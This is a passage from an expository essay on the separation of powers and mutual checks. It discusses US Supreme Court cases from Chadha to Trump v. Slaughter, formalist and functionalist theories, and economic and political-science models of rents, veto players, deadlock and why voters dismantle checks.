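The majority held that the House had done legislative work without the Senate and the president, not that it had done another branch's work. *Chadha* therefore protected two checks that the Constitution lists, the second chamber and the president's veto, by removing one that it does not list. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed only with the result, made the strict separationist's complaint. He thought the House had acted as a court by deciding that six particular people did not meet a legal standard, and that it had done so without giving them a hearing.

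In a separate dissent, which White joined, Justice William Rehnquist objected that the Court had struck down the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. He doubted that Congress would have granted the power without the veto. If he was right, the ruling gave the executive more authority than Congress had agreed to give it.

Since 1996 Congress has had a lawful substitute, a fast procedure for cancelling agency rules by a resolution of both chambers. The president can veto the resolution, so the procedure rarely restrains the president whose administration made the rules. Congress has used it mainly after a new president took office and wanted to undo a predecessor's rules.

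### A budget officer whom Congress could dismiss

In 1985 Congress set targets for reducing the federal deficit and arranged for automatic cuts if it missed them. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's auditing office, would calculate the cuts, and the president would have to order them without changes. The law was meant to restrain both Congress and the president, since neither had been willing to make the cuts openly.

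The president appointed the comptroller general to a fifteen-year term with the Senate's consent, but Congress could dismiss him for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove is under its control and may not execute the laws. Burger, again writing for the majority, compared the arrangement to a legislative veto. He reasoned that if Congress could dismiss an officer for the way he carried out a law, it could in effect cancel his decisions. He concluded that once Congress has passed a law, it can control the law's execution only by passing another.

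White dissented because he thought the danger was imaginary. Congress could dismiss the comptroller general only by a joint resolution, which the president could veto, and it had never dismissed one. White thought this protection and a fifteen-year term made the comptroller general more independent than almost anyone else who could have done the job. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the unused dismissal power and kept the budget law, which would have ended the control that worried the majority and preserved the restraint on deficits.

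### Formalism and functionalism

Lawyers call Burger's approach in these cases formalism and White's functionalism. Merrill (1992) points out in *The Constitutional Principle of Separation of Powers* that each label covers two things, one of which is a method. Formalists treat the constitutional structure as a set of rules that courts must apply whatever the consequences, while functionalists ask whether an arrangement serves the structure's purposes, above all individual liberty.

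Formalists read the Constitution as assigning each function exclusively to one branch unless the text makes an exception, as it does for the veto. Merrill equates this reading with Vile's pure doctrine plus the exceptions in the text. Functionalists think that many activities belong to more than one function. Most functionalists protect only a core of work for each branch, and they want each branch to keep enough power to check the others. The most extreme functionalists ignore the functions altogether, which turns their view into a theory of checks and balances.

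A formalist has to classify acts, and Madison doubted that anyone could always do so. Kurland (1986), in *The Rise and Fall of the "Doctrine" of Separation of Powers*, cites Madison's admission in *The Federalist 37* that nobody had yet defined the three kinds of power with enough certainty. Kurland thought judges had therefore often settled disputes by attaching a label. *Chadha* shows the difficulty: Burger called the House's resolution legislative and Powell called it judicial, though both found it unconstitutional.

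Functionalism, by contrast, focuses on the question that matters to anyone worried about power, but it gives judges little to measure. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) shows how widely two judges can disagree. A 1978 law provided for an independent counsel to investigate the president and other senior officials, who might otherwise control investigations of themselves. If the attorney general found reasonable grounds to go further, a panel of judges chose the counsel, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause.

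Rehnquist, by then chief justice, wrote for the seven justices who upheld the law. He asked whether the limit on dismissal prevented the president from performing his constitutional duties, and found that it did not, because the attorney general could still remove a counsel who misbehaved. Congress had also kept no control over the counsel.

Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, argued that prosecution is executive work and that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, so a law that takes away any part of it is invalid. He argued that the law also failed the majority's own test, because a prosecutor with a single target and no competing cases has every reason to keep investigating, and the threat of such an investigation weakens a president in his disputes with Congress. By 1999, when Congress let the law expire, both parties shared some of these worries.

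### The line-item veto

The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 was a check on Congress. Legislators often put spending for their own districts into large bills that a president could hardly refuse. The act let the president sign such a bill and then, within five days, cancel individual spending items or tax benefits limited to a few taxpayers. He had to determine that each cancellation would reduce the deficit without harming essential government work or the national interest. Congress could restore an item by passing a new bill, which he could veto.

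In 1997, President Clinton used the Line Item Veto Act to cancel provisions including one that relieved New York of a large repayment to the federal government. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), six justices held the act unconstitutional. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that a president vetoes a whole bill before it becomes law, whereas Clinton had changed laws already in force. The Constitution gives presidents no power to amend statutes, and Congress could not grant that power by ordinary legislation.

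Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that Clinton had used a power the statute gave him, as presidents do when a law lets them decide whether to spend money, and had repealed nothing. He saw no threat to the balance between the branches, since Congress had set the conditions, could exempt any item in advance and could take the power back. Scalia, the most committed formalist on the Court, also dissented on the merits. Congress had often authorised presidents to decline to spend money, and he thought cancelling an item of spending was no different. Formalists who agree that the president may not legislate can therefore disagree about whether he has done so.

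The five cases look like this side by side:

| Case | Device | Whom it restrained | What Congress kept for itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buckley* | Legislative leaders choose election commissioners | President | Appointments | Struck down |
| *Chadha* | One chamber cancels executive decisions | Executive officials | A veto | Struck down |
| *Bowsher* | Comptroller general sets budget cuts | Congress and president | Dismissal | Struck down |
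| *Morrison* | Judges appoint a prosecutor | President and senior officials | Nothing | Upheld |
| *Clinton* | President cancels items in a law | Congress | Nothing | Struck down |

Before *Clinton*, Merrill noted that the Court's results were more consistent than its reasoning. The Court used formalism to strike down laws that gave Congress power over government by means other than legislation, and functionalism to uphold laws that moved work between the other two branches. On the day it decided *Bowsher*, the Court also used functionalism to let an agency decide certain private lawsuits, and four justices joined both majorities. Merrill observed that neither theory, applied consistently, would produce this pattern.

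Under one proposed rule, every federal office must answer to one of the three branches and obey the limits on that branch, but Congress may distribute functions among them as it likes. A committee of legislators could not veto agency decisions, because anyone acting for Congress would have to follow the procedure for making laws. Judges would not have to define executive power, but they would still have to decide when an office answers to a branch. For example, it is not obvious whether a prosecutor whom the attorney general can dismiss only for good cause answers to the president.

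*Clinton* does not fit the old pattern well, because Congress gave power to the president through a properly enacted law and kept none for itself.

### Magill's two aims

In *The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law* (2000), the law professor Elizabeth Magill argued that formalists and functionalists share a mistake. In her view, both accept the familiar picture in which the Constitution gives three functions to three branches and equips each branch to defend itself and police the others. This picture combines the aim of keeping the functions in different hands with the aim of keeping the branches in balance by maintaining tension and competition between them.

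Magill denied that separating the functions produces the balance. A legislature that only makes general laws can still deny an executive money, and we cannot infer the branches' relative strength from the fact that they have different jobs. A balance could also exist without any separation, as it might between the king's two daughters in the earlier example, who each held every power in half the realm.

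Her distinction helps explain why Burger and White seemed to talk past each other in *Chadha*. Burger asked what kind of act the resolution was, while White asked what would happen to Congress's influence once it had delegated so much power and could take back so little. Answering one question does not settle the other, yet each man presented his answer as the meaning of the separation of powers. Kurland had drawn a similar distinction in 1986, when he wrote that checks and balances require two bodies to join in a decision rather than stay separate.

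Magill also objects that treating separation only as a means to balance hides the other reasons for separating functions. A citizen on trial, for example, wants a judge who did not write the law or bring the charge, whether or not that arrangement restrains the president.

A defender of the usual picture can reply that the two aims are loosely connected. A branch has bargaining power only if it does some work that the others cannot do themselves. For example, Congress must take account of prosecutors because it cannot prosecute. But this is the negative check again, and it does not show that the branches will be equal or that one could stop another from encroaching.

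Magill's second article, *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), is more sceptical. It claims that in contested cases there is no principled way to tell the powers apart, and that nobody knows how to measure balance or predict what will upset it. Nor does a branch have a single interest, since it consists of people and smaller bodies with their own incentives. The question of whether Congress has gained on the presidency may therefore have no answer. Magill found some comfort in the fact that government authority is widely scattered anyway, though not by a division of three powers among three branches.

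Formalists can accept that some acts are hard to classify and still maintain that others are easy. Nobody seriously doubts, for example, that bringing a criminal charge is executive work. The objection to measuring balance is harder to answer. In *Morrison*, the Court avoided the vagueness of "balance" by asking only whether the law stopped the president from doing his job, but the seven justices in the majority and Scalia in dissent still reached opposite conclusions from the same facts.

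If judges can neither classify powers nor weigh them, perhaps they should leave most of these disputes alone. Zasloff (2004), in *Taking Politics Seriously*, reached that conclusion about California, where a court had ruled against a powerful coastal planning commission. He argued that state judges should respect the bargains governors and legislators make over administration, except in emergencies or where a specific clause forbids the arrangement. But a governor who signs such a bargain may bind successors who would have refused it.

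### Manning's particular clauses

John Manning of Harvard Law School argued in *Separation of Powers as Ordinary Interpretation* (2011) that the federal Constitution contains no general principle of separation for courts to enforce. Several early state constitutions included a clause declaring the powers separate, but the federal Constitution has none. Madison proposed an amendment to add one in 1789, which the House approved and the Senate rejected.

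Manning held that the Constitution contains many particular arrangements rather than one broad principle, and that each arrangement was a compromise about how far to separate or blend powers. Judges who infer a broad principle and use it to settle a case may upset that compromise. He criticized both formalists, who find strict separation behind the text, and functionalists, who find balance behind it, for replacing the clauses with a purpose. He thought that where a clause prescribes a procedure, courts should enforce it without adding to it. Where the text is silent or unclear, they should usually respect the choice Congress made under its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for running the government.

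On this approach the result in *Buckley* is sound, because a clause specifies who may appoint officers. *Chadha* also looks right if the clauses on passing laws apply to a resolution under an existing statute, but that was the point in dispute. The Constitution requires presentation to the president when the agreement of both chambers is "necessary", and White argued that a lawful veto by one chamber did not need the other's agreement. Relying on a particular clause can therefore leave judges with the same disagreement they had about the general principle.

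Formalists also reply that the clauses vesting legislative, executive and judicial power are themselves particular clauses, and Scalia read them as dividing the whole of government. Manning thought they were too general to settle most questions about how Congress may organise the executive. Waldron, arguing more from political theory than from constitutional law, thinks separation can be a sound principle whether or not the text contains it.

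### The removal of commissioners

All these positions bear on the independent agencies, whose heads a president traditionally could not dismiss at will. The Federal Trade Commission, created in 1914, has five members who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a unanimous Court upheld that protection, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

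In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts based his reasoning on the separation of powers. He classed all of the commission's work, including writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies, as executing the law. Because the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, he reasoned, the commissioners use the president's power and the president must be able to remove them. Roberts also answered the claim that their independence was a useful check. He wrote that officials shielded from the president are still subject to politics and often become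 more obedient to Congress, while voters lose track of whom to blame. Centinel had made much the same argument for clear responsibility in 1787, though he wanted voters to watch an assembly rather than a president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, found no clause in the Constitution that gives presidents unlimited power to remove officers. The only removal power it spells out is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. She read the text's silence as leaving the matter to legislation, which is close to Manning's approach. In her view, *Chadha* was different because it rested on explicit provisions, and *Bowsher* was different because Congress had reserved for itself the power to dismiss an officer. Here Congress had only limited the reasons a president could give for dismissing one.

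The two sides also disagreed about the debates of 1789, when Madison persuaded the House that presidents could remove officers without the Senate. Roberts thought that decision meant Congress could not limit the removal power. Sotomayor thought it settled only whether the Senate had to consent, and left Congress free to limit the grounds for dismissal.

Sotomayor defended for-cause protection as a check on the president, arguing that it lets expert bodies decide some questions without complete partisan control. Without it, she wrote, the president rises above the other branches and can defy laws he has a duty to execute. The majority left open whether its rule covers the Federal Reserve or the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The ABA Journal quoted Sotomayor's complaint that the new theory was all-encompassing yet "subject to necessary but undefined exceptions".

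Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about what the ruling would do to the separation it was meant to restore. Congress had given the agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected their heads to be hard to dismiss. He wrote that those powers "have just been reassigned to the President". A president can veto any bill to take them back, so Congress may need two thirds of each chamber to recover powers it granted by simple majorities. The legislature in the pollution example faced the same problem.

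Gorsuch wanted courts to separate powers further by stopping Congress from delegating legislative power and returning private disputes to independent judges and juries. Sotomayor suggested that if the commission had acquired too many powers, the Court could have taken away the excess powers and left the commissioners' protection in place.

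## Whether mutual checks restrain officials: models and evidence

The justices in *Slaughter* disagreed partly about how officials would behave once a president could dismiss them. Reading the Constitution's text can't settle such predictions. Economists have examined the logic of such predictions with models in which politicians want money and office, and political scientists have compared how governments act under different rules and parties.

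### Three ways to control a budget

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) presents a standard model of how checks might protect voters. Its players are the voters, an executive and a legislature. Officials can divert public money to themselves, through anything from embezzlement to perks, and economists call what they take "rents". The voters' only means of control is to re-elect officials who have served them well enough and dismiss the rest.

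In a simplified example with invented figures, the government has a budget of 100 each year, and whatever officials do not take pays for public services. Voters first set a standard for services, officials then take what they want, and voters re-elect them only if services meet the standard. Officials value money a year from now at 80 per cent of money today, so a fixed sum every year is worth five times that sum to them (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5).

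Suppose one ruler controls an annual budget of 100, and staying in office is worth five times what he keeps each year. He can take the whole budget at once and lose office, so voters have to let him keep enough to make staying worthwhile. If they let him keep 20 a year, staying is worth 5 × 20 = 100, as much as he could steal, and voters get services worth 80 a year. If they insisted on 90, staying would be worth only 50, and he would take everything.

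Suppose there are two branches and either can draw on the budget without the other's consent. A branch that decides to grab what it can will get everything the other leaves. If each normally takes 16.7, the most either can grab is 83.3, exactly five times its normal take. Voters can't push the combined take below 33.3 a year, so they receive 66.7. They are worse off than under one ruler because they have to pay for the restraint of two officials, each of whom could take most of the money.

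Economists call this a common-pool problem, like the overgrazing of a shared pasture. The problem can get worse, because a branch that expects the other to take everything has no reason to leave anything behind. The three economists warned in an earlier version of the paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), that separating powers can harm voters for this reason.

In the third arrangement, no money can be diverted unless both branches act. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrowed their treatment of checks from Persson and colleagues and gave it a simple order of moves. The executive first decides how much officials will divert in total. The legislature then decides how to divide that amount, and since it moves last, it keeps everything. The executive expects this, so it sets the total at zero and citizens receive the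 full 100.

| Arrangement | Officials take | Citizens receive |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 | 80 |
| Two branches, either of which can draw on the budget alone | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Two branches, both of which must act | 0 | 100 |

The zero is unrealistic, because real presidents can use their veto to win some rents and concessions. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) used a nearly identical procedure in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* and called its result extreme for this reason. The ranking of the three arrangements is more informative than the amounts.

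A strict separationist can fairly object that the second arrangement is not separation, because two branches that can both spend the same money have the same function, which the pure doctrine forbids. The example counts against dividing power without either separating functions or requiring the branches to agree.

The third arrangement also draws partly on separation. Neither branch vetoes the other, but each controls a step that the other cannot take, which is how a negative check works. However, both steps are part of making a budget, and the pure doctrine would give that whole job to the legislature. The legislature would then be in the same position as the one ruler, unless the executive could refuse to carry out its decisions.

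Persson and colleagues claimed a second benefit, that separation can give voters information that only officials have. If a ruler spends 30 less on services one year and blames a flood, voters can't tell whether he is lying. A legislature that knows the cost of the flood and gets no share of the missing money has a reason to contradict him if he is.

### Collusion and borrowed information

These benefits depend on the two branches having opposed interests. In the third arrangement, the legislature might offer the executive half of any money diverted. In a single year, the executive has no reason to trust this offer, because the legislature has no reason to pay once the total is set. But the branches deal with each other every year, and an executive that has been cheated can set the next year's total at zero. If this threat makes the promise credible, the two branches will act like one ruler,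 and voters will again have to tolerate a loss of 20.

In the example, voters should still prefer this conspiracy to two branches raiding the budget separately, which costs voters 33.3. Branches that share the proceeds both want to keep the total low enough to stay in office, while branches that act separately care only about their own part.

The legislature also needs information that doesn't come from the executive. If its only figures on the flood come from the ministry that overspent, its agreement does little to check that ministry. Many legislatures, including Congress, employ their own auditors for this reason.

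Several reviewers can catch fewer bad proposals than one working alone if each relies on the others to be careful. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* calls this informational free riding and suggests that systems with many veto points are vulnerable to it. Suppose that a careful reviewer working alone would catch 90 of every 100 bad proposals. If three reviewers rely on one another and each catches only 40 per cent of the bad proposals that reach them, about 22 of the 100 will get through, compared with 10 for the single reviewer. The essay's evidence comes from academic committees, where its author saw this happen only occasionally, so it gives reason to worry about legislatures but doesn't prove that they behave this way.

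### Parties instead of branches

The branches do not need to bargain if the same party runs both. This is the central point of Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes's criticism of the usual account of checks and balances in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). According to *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, NYU Law's summary of a lecture Pildes gave on the subject, the main competition in government is between parties rather than between the executive, the legislature and the courts.

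Madison expected ambitious officials to defend the powers of their own offices. Levinson and Pildes doubted that members of Congress have much reason to do so. Members' re-election depends heavily on their party's reputation, and most care more about policy than about which branch makes it. A member whose party holds the presidency can often get more of what she wants by helping the president than by defending Congress's powers. When the other party holds the presidency, the same motives lead her to resist the president.

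Studies of unified and divided government support much of this. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran examined important postwar laws and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the other party. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse (2005) found that presidents began major military operations less often when the opposition held more seats in Congress, but found no such pattern for minor operations.

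Studies differ on whether Congress investigates the executive more often under divided government. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that high-profile investigations were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) later counted investigative hearings over a longer period and found more under divided government, especially in the House. The two results may be compatible, since a scandal big enough for Mayhew's list can force even the president's allies to investigate, while the president's opponents will also look into smaller matters.

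All of these comparisons cover a small number of presidencies. Voters also often give Congress to the opposition after a president has become unpopular. Some of the resistance presidents meet under divided government may therefore come from their unpopularity, which would also make their own party less loyal.

Impeachment fits the argument about parties fairly well, as the Mayorkas case showed. But seven Republican senators voted to acquit Andrew Johnson in 1868, and six Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted for the first article against Nixon in 1974. Party loyalty varies, and it has grown stronger since Nixon's time. Pildes (2010) wrote in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* that the two parties were further apart than at any time since the late nineteenth century.

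*Separation of Powers? Or Separation of Parties?* (2021), a blog post from The Constitutionalist, accepts that parties check one another but does not regard this as the separation of powers working as it should. It treats legislators who defend Congress's powers only against the other party's presidents as evidence that the system has broken down. That may be right as a judgment of what legislators ought to do, but it doesn't explain what would make them do it.

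Wald (2007), a retired chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, writing with a law professor, argued that Congress had let its own workings deteriorate over several decades until it could not stand up to an overbearing executive even when it wanted to. The columnist David Broder, quoted in Balkinization (2006), concluded from a book by two scholars of Congress that voters needed to elect more people committed to Congress as an institution.

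If Wald's diagnosis is right, better staff and procedures would strengthen Congress under any president. But if Levinson and Pildes are right, a majority loyal to the president will leave such tools unused, so it makes more sense to give powers to the minority. They favoured opposition rights for the United States similar to those in Germany, where a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can compel it to set up a committee of inquiry.

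The constitutional powers of the branches still matter if their argument is right. An opposition party that wins the House can obstruct a president only because the House has to agree to laws and spending. Party competition can supply the personal motives that Madison wanted officials to have, but only while different parties hold the offices.

The argument also applies less to judges, who do not have to seek re-election. The tariff disputes of 2025 and 2026 are an example, because Republicans then controlled the presidency and both chambers. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada. Four Republicans joined the Democrats, but Republican leaders in the House kept the resolution from a vote. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency statute Trump had used did not authorise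 tariffs. Republican presidents had appointed three of the six justices in the majority, including two appointed by Trump. These three justices checked the president when most Republican legislators would not, though one case cannot measure judicial independence.

### Deadlock

Checks that prevent officials from stealing can also make them unable to govern. The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the most general account of this problem in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player never enlarges the set of possible changes and may shrink it.

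A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing policy. Suppose there are five possible pension reforms, A to E. The lower chamber would accept any of them, the president would accept B, C and D, and the upper chamber would accept C, D and E. Only C and D can pass. A fourth veto player can block C or D but cannot make A passable, since the president and the upper chamber would still refuse it.

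Adding a veto player sometimes doesn't change which policies can pass. If the existing players would accept only C and D, and a new constitutional court would accept B, C, D and E, then C and D can still pass. Tsebelis called this absorption, and it commonly happens when the newcomer's preferences lie between those of the existing players. Counting the bodies whose consent a law needs can therefore be misleading. Two chambers with the same majority, for example, may block no more than one would.

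Tsebelis's theorem holds the existing policy and everyone's preferences fixed. In practice, an additional veto player may change what the others want, for instance by exposing a flaw in C. The players may also trade favours across issues, so that the president accepts A in return for a judge he likes. The theorem describes what a given group can agree on over one question and does not assess whether the existing policy is good.

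Stable policy has some value in itself. In Cox and McCubbins's *The institutional determinants of economic policy outcomes*, the main trade-off is between decisiveness, the ability to change policy, and resoluteness, the ability to stick to it. A government whose legislature must approve any default will borrow more easily, because lenders know that one official cannot cancel the debt alone. But it will also respond more slowly when a bank fails.

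Tsebelis also expected policy stability to shift power to judges and administrators. A legislature that can't agree on a new law can't overrule a court that misreads the existing one or an agency that interprets it too broadly. This is a problem for defenders of checks, because it suggests that enough mutual vetoes among elected officials will leave more decisions to unelected ones.

Estimates of how often American government deadlocks depend on what researchers count. Mayhew found that Congress had passed important laws at nearly the same rate under unified and divided government. Sarah Binder objected in *Stalemate* (2003) that counting the laws passed ignores the proposals that failed. She compared the laws passed with the issues on the public agenda and found that legislation failed more often when different parties shared control, when the two chambers disagreed, and when few legislators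 were moderates.

Deadlock can also occur when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. On 1 October 2025, much of the federal government shut down for a record 43 days because Congress had not passed a budget. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, but ending Senate debate on most bills takes sixty of the hundred votes, and the Democrats had enough seats to withhold them. The Senate created this rule itself, giving the minority party a veto that the framers did not include in the Constitution.

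### Why voters remove checks

Voters in several Latin American countries have approved constitutions that weakened checks, which is puzzling if checks protect citizens from officials who steal. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those who voted in Venezuela backed a constitution that abolished the upper chamber and gave President Hugo Chávez more legislative power. Voters approved similar constitutions in Ecuador in 2008, with 64 per cent in favour, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61 per cent.

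Acemoglu and colleagues offered an explanation that does not assume voters are foolish or deceived. Their model describes a country with a poor majority and a rich minority. The poor elect a president who cares about them but also wants money for himself. The rich cannot win elections, but they are sometimes organised well enough to bribe the president.

Citizens first vote on whether to have checks, and then elect a president and a legislature, represented by a single legislator. Next, everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organise. If they have, they make their offers. Finally, the officials set policy. Without checks, the president decides everything. With checks, he proposes taxes, payments to the poor and rents for officials, and the legislator may change only who gets the rents. As in the earlier budget example, the legislator would take all the rents, so the president proposes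 none.

Suppose taxes can raise 40. The figures are again invented, but the results follow from the model's equations. An unchecked president keeps 8 and gives the poor 32. The rich can't profitably bribe him. He already has the combination he likes best, so any bribe he would accept must fully compensate him for moving away from it, and that would cost the rich at least as much as they could gain.

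A president under checks gives the poor all 40 if nobody bribes him. But because he gets no rents, even a modest bribe is very attractive to him. If he cares enough about money, the rich can pay him less than 8 to give the poor nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that checks make the president more honest but also "cheaper to buy".

The poor are certain to receive 32 without checks, whereas with checks they receive 40, or nothing if there is a bribe. If the probability of a bribe is 10 per cent, they can expect 36 with checks and should keep them. At 30 per cent, they can expect only 28 and should vote to remove them. The two choices are equally good at 20 per cent, which is the share of tax revenue that an unchecked president would keep.

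If taxes could raise 80, the president in this model would still keep 8, and the poor would remove the checks once the risk of bribery passed 10 per cent. The poor have more to lose from a bribed president when there is more to redistribute. In an extension of the model, greater inequality has a similar effect, so checks should be least secure in unequal countries with a well-organised elite.

The result depends on what the president wants. The poor would never give up checks on a president who cared only about money, since without checks that president would keep all the revenue. A president with no interest in money would treat the poor equally well with or without checks. A president who cared somewhat about money, but more about the poor than the president in the example does, would sell only part of the payments to the poor.

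For evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues looked at how supporters of the new constitutions in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia had defended them. Many said that an oligarchy controlled the legislature and had to be broken, which fits the idea that the rich were using the checks. But the three economists acknowledged that the presidents never said in their speeches that checks had made them cheaper to bribe. The case studies show that voters worried about the elite's power, but not whether the elite exercised it through bribery.

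Forteza and Pereyra pointed to cases that do not fit this explanation well. In the 1990s Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina won popular support while increasing their control over the courts. Both were pursuing market reforms that the rich largely favoured, so the rich had little reason to pay either president to abandon them.

Forteza and Pereyra proposed instead that voters remove checks when they think the checks are blocking a reform the country needs. In their model the president knows whether the reform is needed, the voters don't, and the legislature always opposes it. Suppose voters lose 1 from having the wrong policy and 0.3 from the rents an unchecked president would take. If they keep the checks, the reform fails, and they lose 1 if it was needed. If they remove the checks, the reform passes, and they lose 0.3, plus another 1 if it was not needed. They should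 remove the checks if they think the reform is more than 65 per cent likely to be needed.

A president whose aims are close to the voters' will ask for special powers only when reform is needed, so the request is good evidence that it is needed, and voters will agree. A president who wants reform whatever the circumstances, or who wants the rents badly enough, will always ask. Voters learn nothing from that request and have to rely on their own opinion of reform. If that opinion is favourable enough, they will sometimes grant the powers for a reform they did not need.

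This account covers presidents of the left and the right, but it assumes that the legislature always opposes reform. Forteza and Pereyra concede that their interesting results depend on this assumption. The assumption is more plausible for a divided legislature than for one in which the president's party has a majority, as it often has had in Latin America.

Both models also end after a single round of policy, which is a serious omission because their voters do not have to consider what an unchecked president might do to the next election. Ecuador's new constitution let President Correa run for two more terms, and President Morales of Bolivia removed his one-term limit. Voters who consider only the money such a president will take may underestimate what they are giving up.

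### Parliamentary government

A parliament that chooses the prime minister can also dismiss the whole cabinet by a vote of no confidence. Strict separation of powers forbids this power, which is stronger than any Congress has over the executive short of impeachment. But a prime minister usually leads the majority party, whose members would risk their own seats by bringing the government down.

In *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (2000), Persson, Roland and Tabellini compared parliamentary and presidential government in a further model. The parliamentary system produced more rents for politicians, as expected if a united majority acts like the colluding branches in the budget example. It also spent more on public goods, which benefit everyone, and redistributed towards the majority. The presidential system spent too little on public goods and favoured powerful minorities. A citizen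 could reasonably accept somewhat more waste under a parliamentary system in return for more public goods.

Other models rank the two systems differently. Chari, Jones and Marimon (1997), in *The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies*, studied spending that benefits single districts while every district pays the taxes. Each district wants a representative who will secure money for it, so a parliament acting alone spends too much. A president with enough power can prevent this, which supports a strong veto.

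Vlaicu's *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures* (2009) is more favourable to parliaments. In his model, an executive appointed by an elected legislature can perform better than one elected directly by voters, particularly when policy is complicated, even though legislators are themselves imperfect agents of the voters. His argument for fusing the two branches is about supervision, while Chari and colleagues were concerned with spending.

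In *The New Separation of Powers*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2000) recommended "constrained parliamentarianism" as an alternative to both American separation and a sovereign parliament. One of his examples was Japan, where the Americans who drafted the postwar constitution did not impose a presidency like their own. Japan's prime minister and cabinet need the confidence of its parliament, the Diet, but a written constitution, a bill of rights and a supreme court limit what the Diet can enact.

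Ackerman objected to the American system because the president and Congress are elected separately and can each claim to speak for the people. If they disagree, they may deadlock, and a frustrated president may be tempted to rule by decree. He preferred to let the winners of an election govern while independent bodies, including a constitutional court and a separate institution to investigate corruption, restrained them. His design gives up the separation between legislature and executive but keeps judging and auditing independent of both.

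Mutual checks work only if the independent bodies use their powers. Japan's Supreme Court has struck down only about a dozen statutes since 1947. Either the Diet has learned to stay within the constitution or the judges have been reluctant to intervene.

Party systems make the contrast between parliamentary and presidential government less sharp. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum argued that parties and electoral rules can fuse powers that a constitution separates, and can also do the reverse. Britain and Denmark, for example, are both parliamentary. A British prime minister with a large majority can expect to pass most of her bills, but a Danish prime minister without a majority has to bargain with other parties over much of his programme, much as an American president does with an opposition Congress.

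Robinson and Torvik (2016) argued that presidential systems separate powers but do not necessarily have more checks than parliamentary ones. They studied developing countries, where they thought American-style checks do not work.

### Comparing countries

Using data on many countries, Persson found in *Do Political Institutions Shape Economic Policy?* that presidential democracies have smaller governments than parliamentary ones. That agrees with a model in Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998), where separating powers leads to a smaller government and less waste. But the size of government cannot by itself show that checks have stopped officials from stealing. Low spending could equally mean that a country has few hospitals, which a later model by the same economists also predicts for presidential systems.

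Countries with presidents also differ from countries with parliaments in many other ways. Most of Latin America is presidential and most of Europe is parliamentary, and the two regions have different histories, incomes and levels of inequality. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but not for something like public trust a century ago, which may have influenced both the constitution a country adopted and how honestly its officials govern today.

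Newer studies often measure how well checks operate rather than relying on the form of the constitution. The Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg publishes yearly scores for legislative and judicial constraints on the executive in most countries. Its experts rate, for example, whether a legislature would investigate an executive that broke the law and whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model combines the ratings into scores from 0 to 1 and estimates the uncertainty in each.

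These scores would distinguish a parliament that questions ministers from one that only has the right to. They are weaker as evidence that constraints cause good government. An expert who knows a government is corrupt may assume its legislature is weak, which would produce a correlation even if checks had no effect. A government may also always obey its courts because the judges never rule against it on anything important. Since the legislative score includes the activity of opposition parties, it cannot separate the effect of rival branches from that of rival parties.

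A better test would follow the same country before and after a change in its rules, but such changes are rare. Persson and Tabellini report that only two of 60 democracies made important reforms to their electoral systems between 1960 and 1990. Reforms of checks on the executive are somewhat easier to find, and the Latin American constitutions are among the clearest examples. But these constitutions came with new presidents, new economic policies and, in Venezuela, a large rise in the price of oil, so a comparison of the years before and after a new constitution measures the combined effect of all these changes.

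## Whether separation or mutual checking is the more basic ideal

Evidence about corruption and deadlock can show what a constitution achieves, but not which of its aims matters for its own sake. A supporter of strict separation could accept that vetoes reduce corruption and still object when the same official writes a rule and judges people under it.

Writers have related separation and mutual checking in four ways. Some think separation is the goal and checks protect it. Others think checking is the goal and dividing the three functions among branches is a convenient way to create rivals. A third group treats the two as independent values, and a fourth derives both from a further purpose, such as freedom or effective government. Magill's distinction between separating functions and balancing branches is compatible with all four views because it leaves open whether either aim depends on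 the other.

### One ideal without the other

The Roman Republic had strong checks between people who held the same office. Each year the citizens elected two consuls, who commanded the armies, summoned the Senate and put bills before the assemblies. Each consul could veto the other's acts. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit, 2024) describes a hierarchy with competing officials at every rank, down to the forty quaestors at the lowest. Ten tribunes heard citizens' appeals against official acts and could veto one another as well as the consuls.

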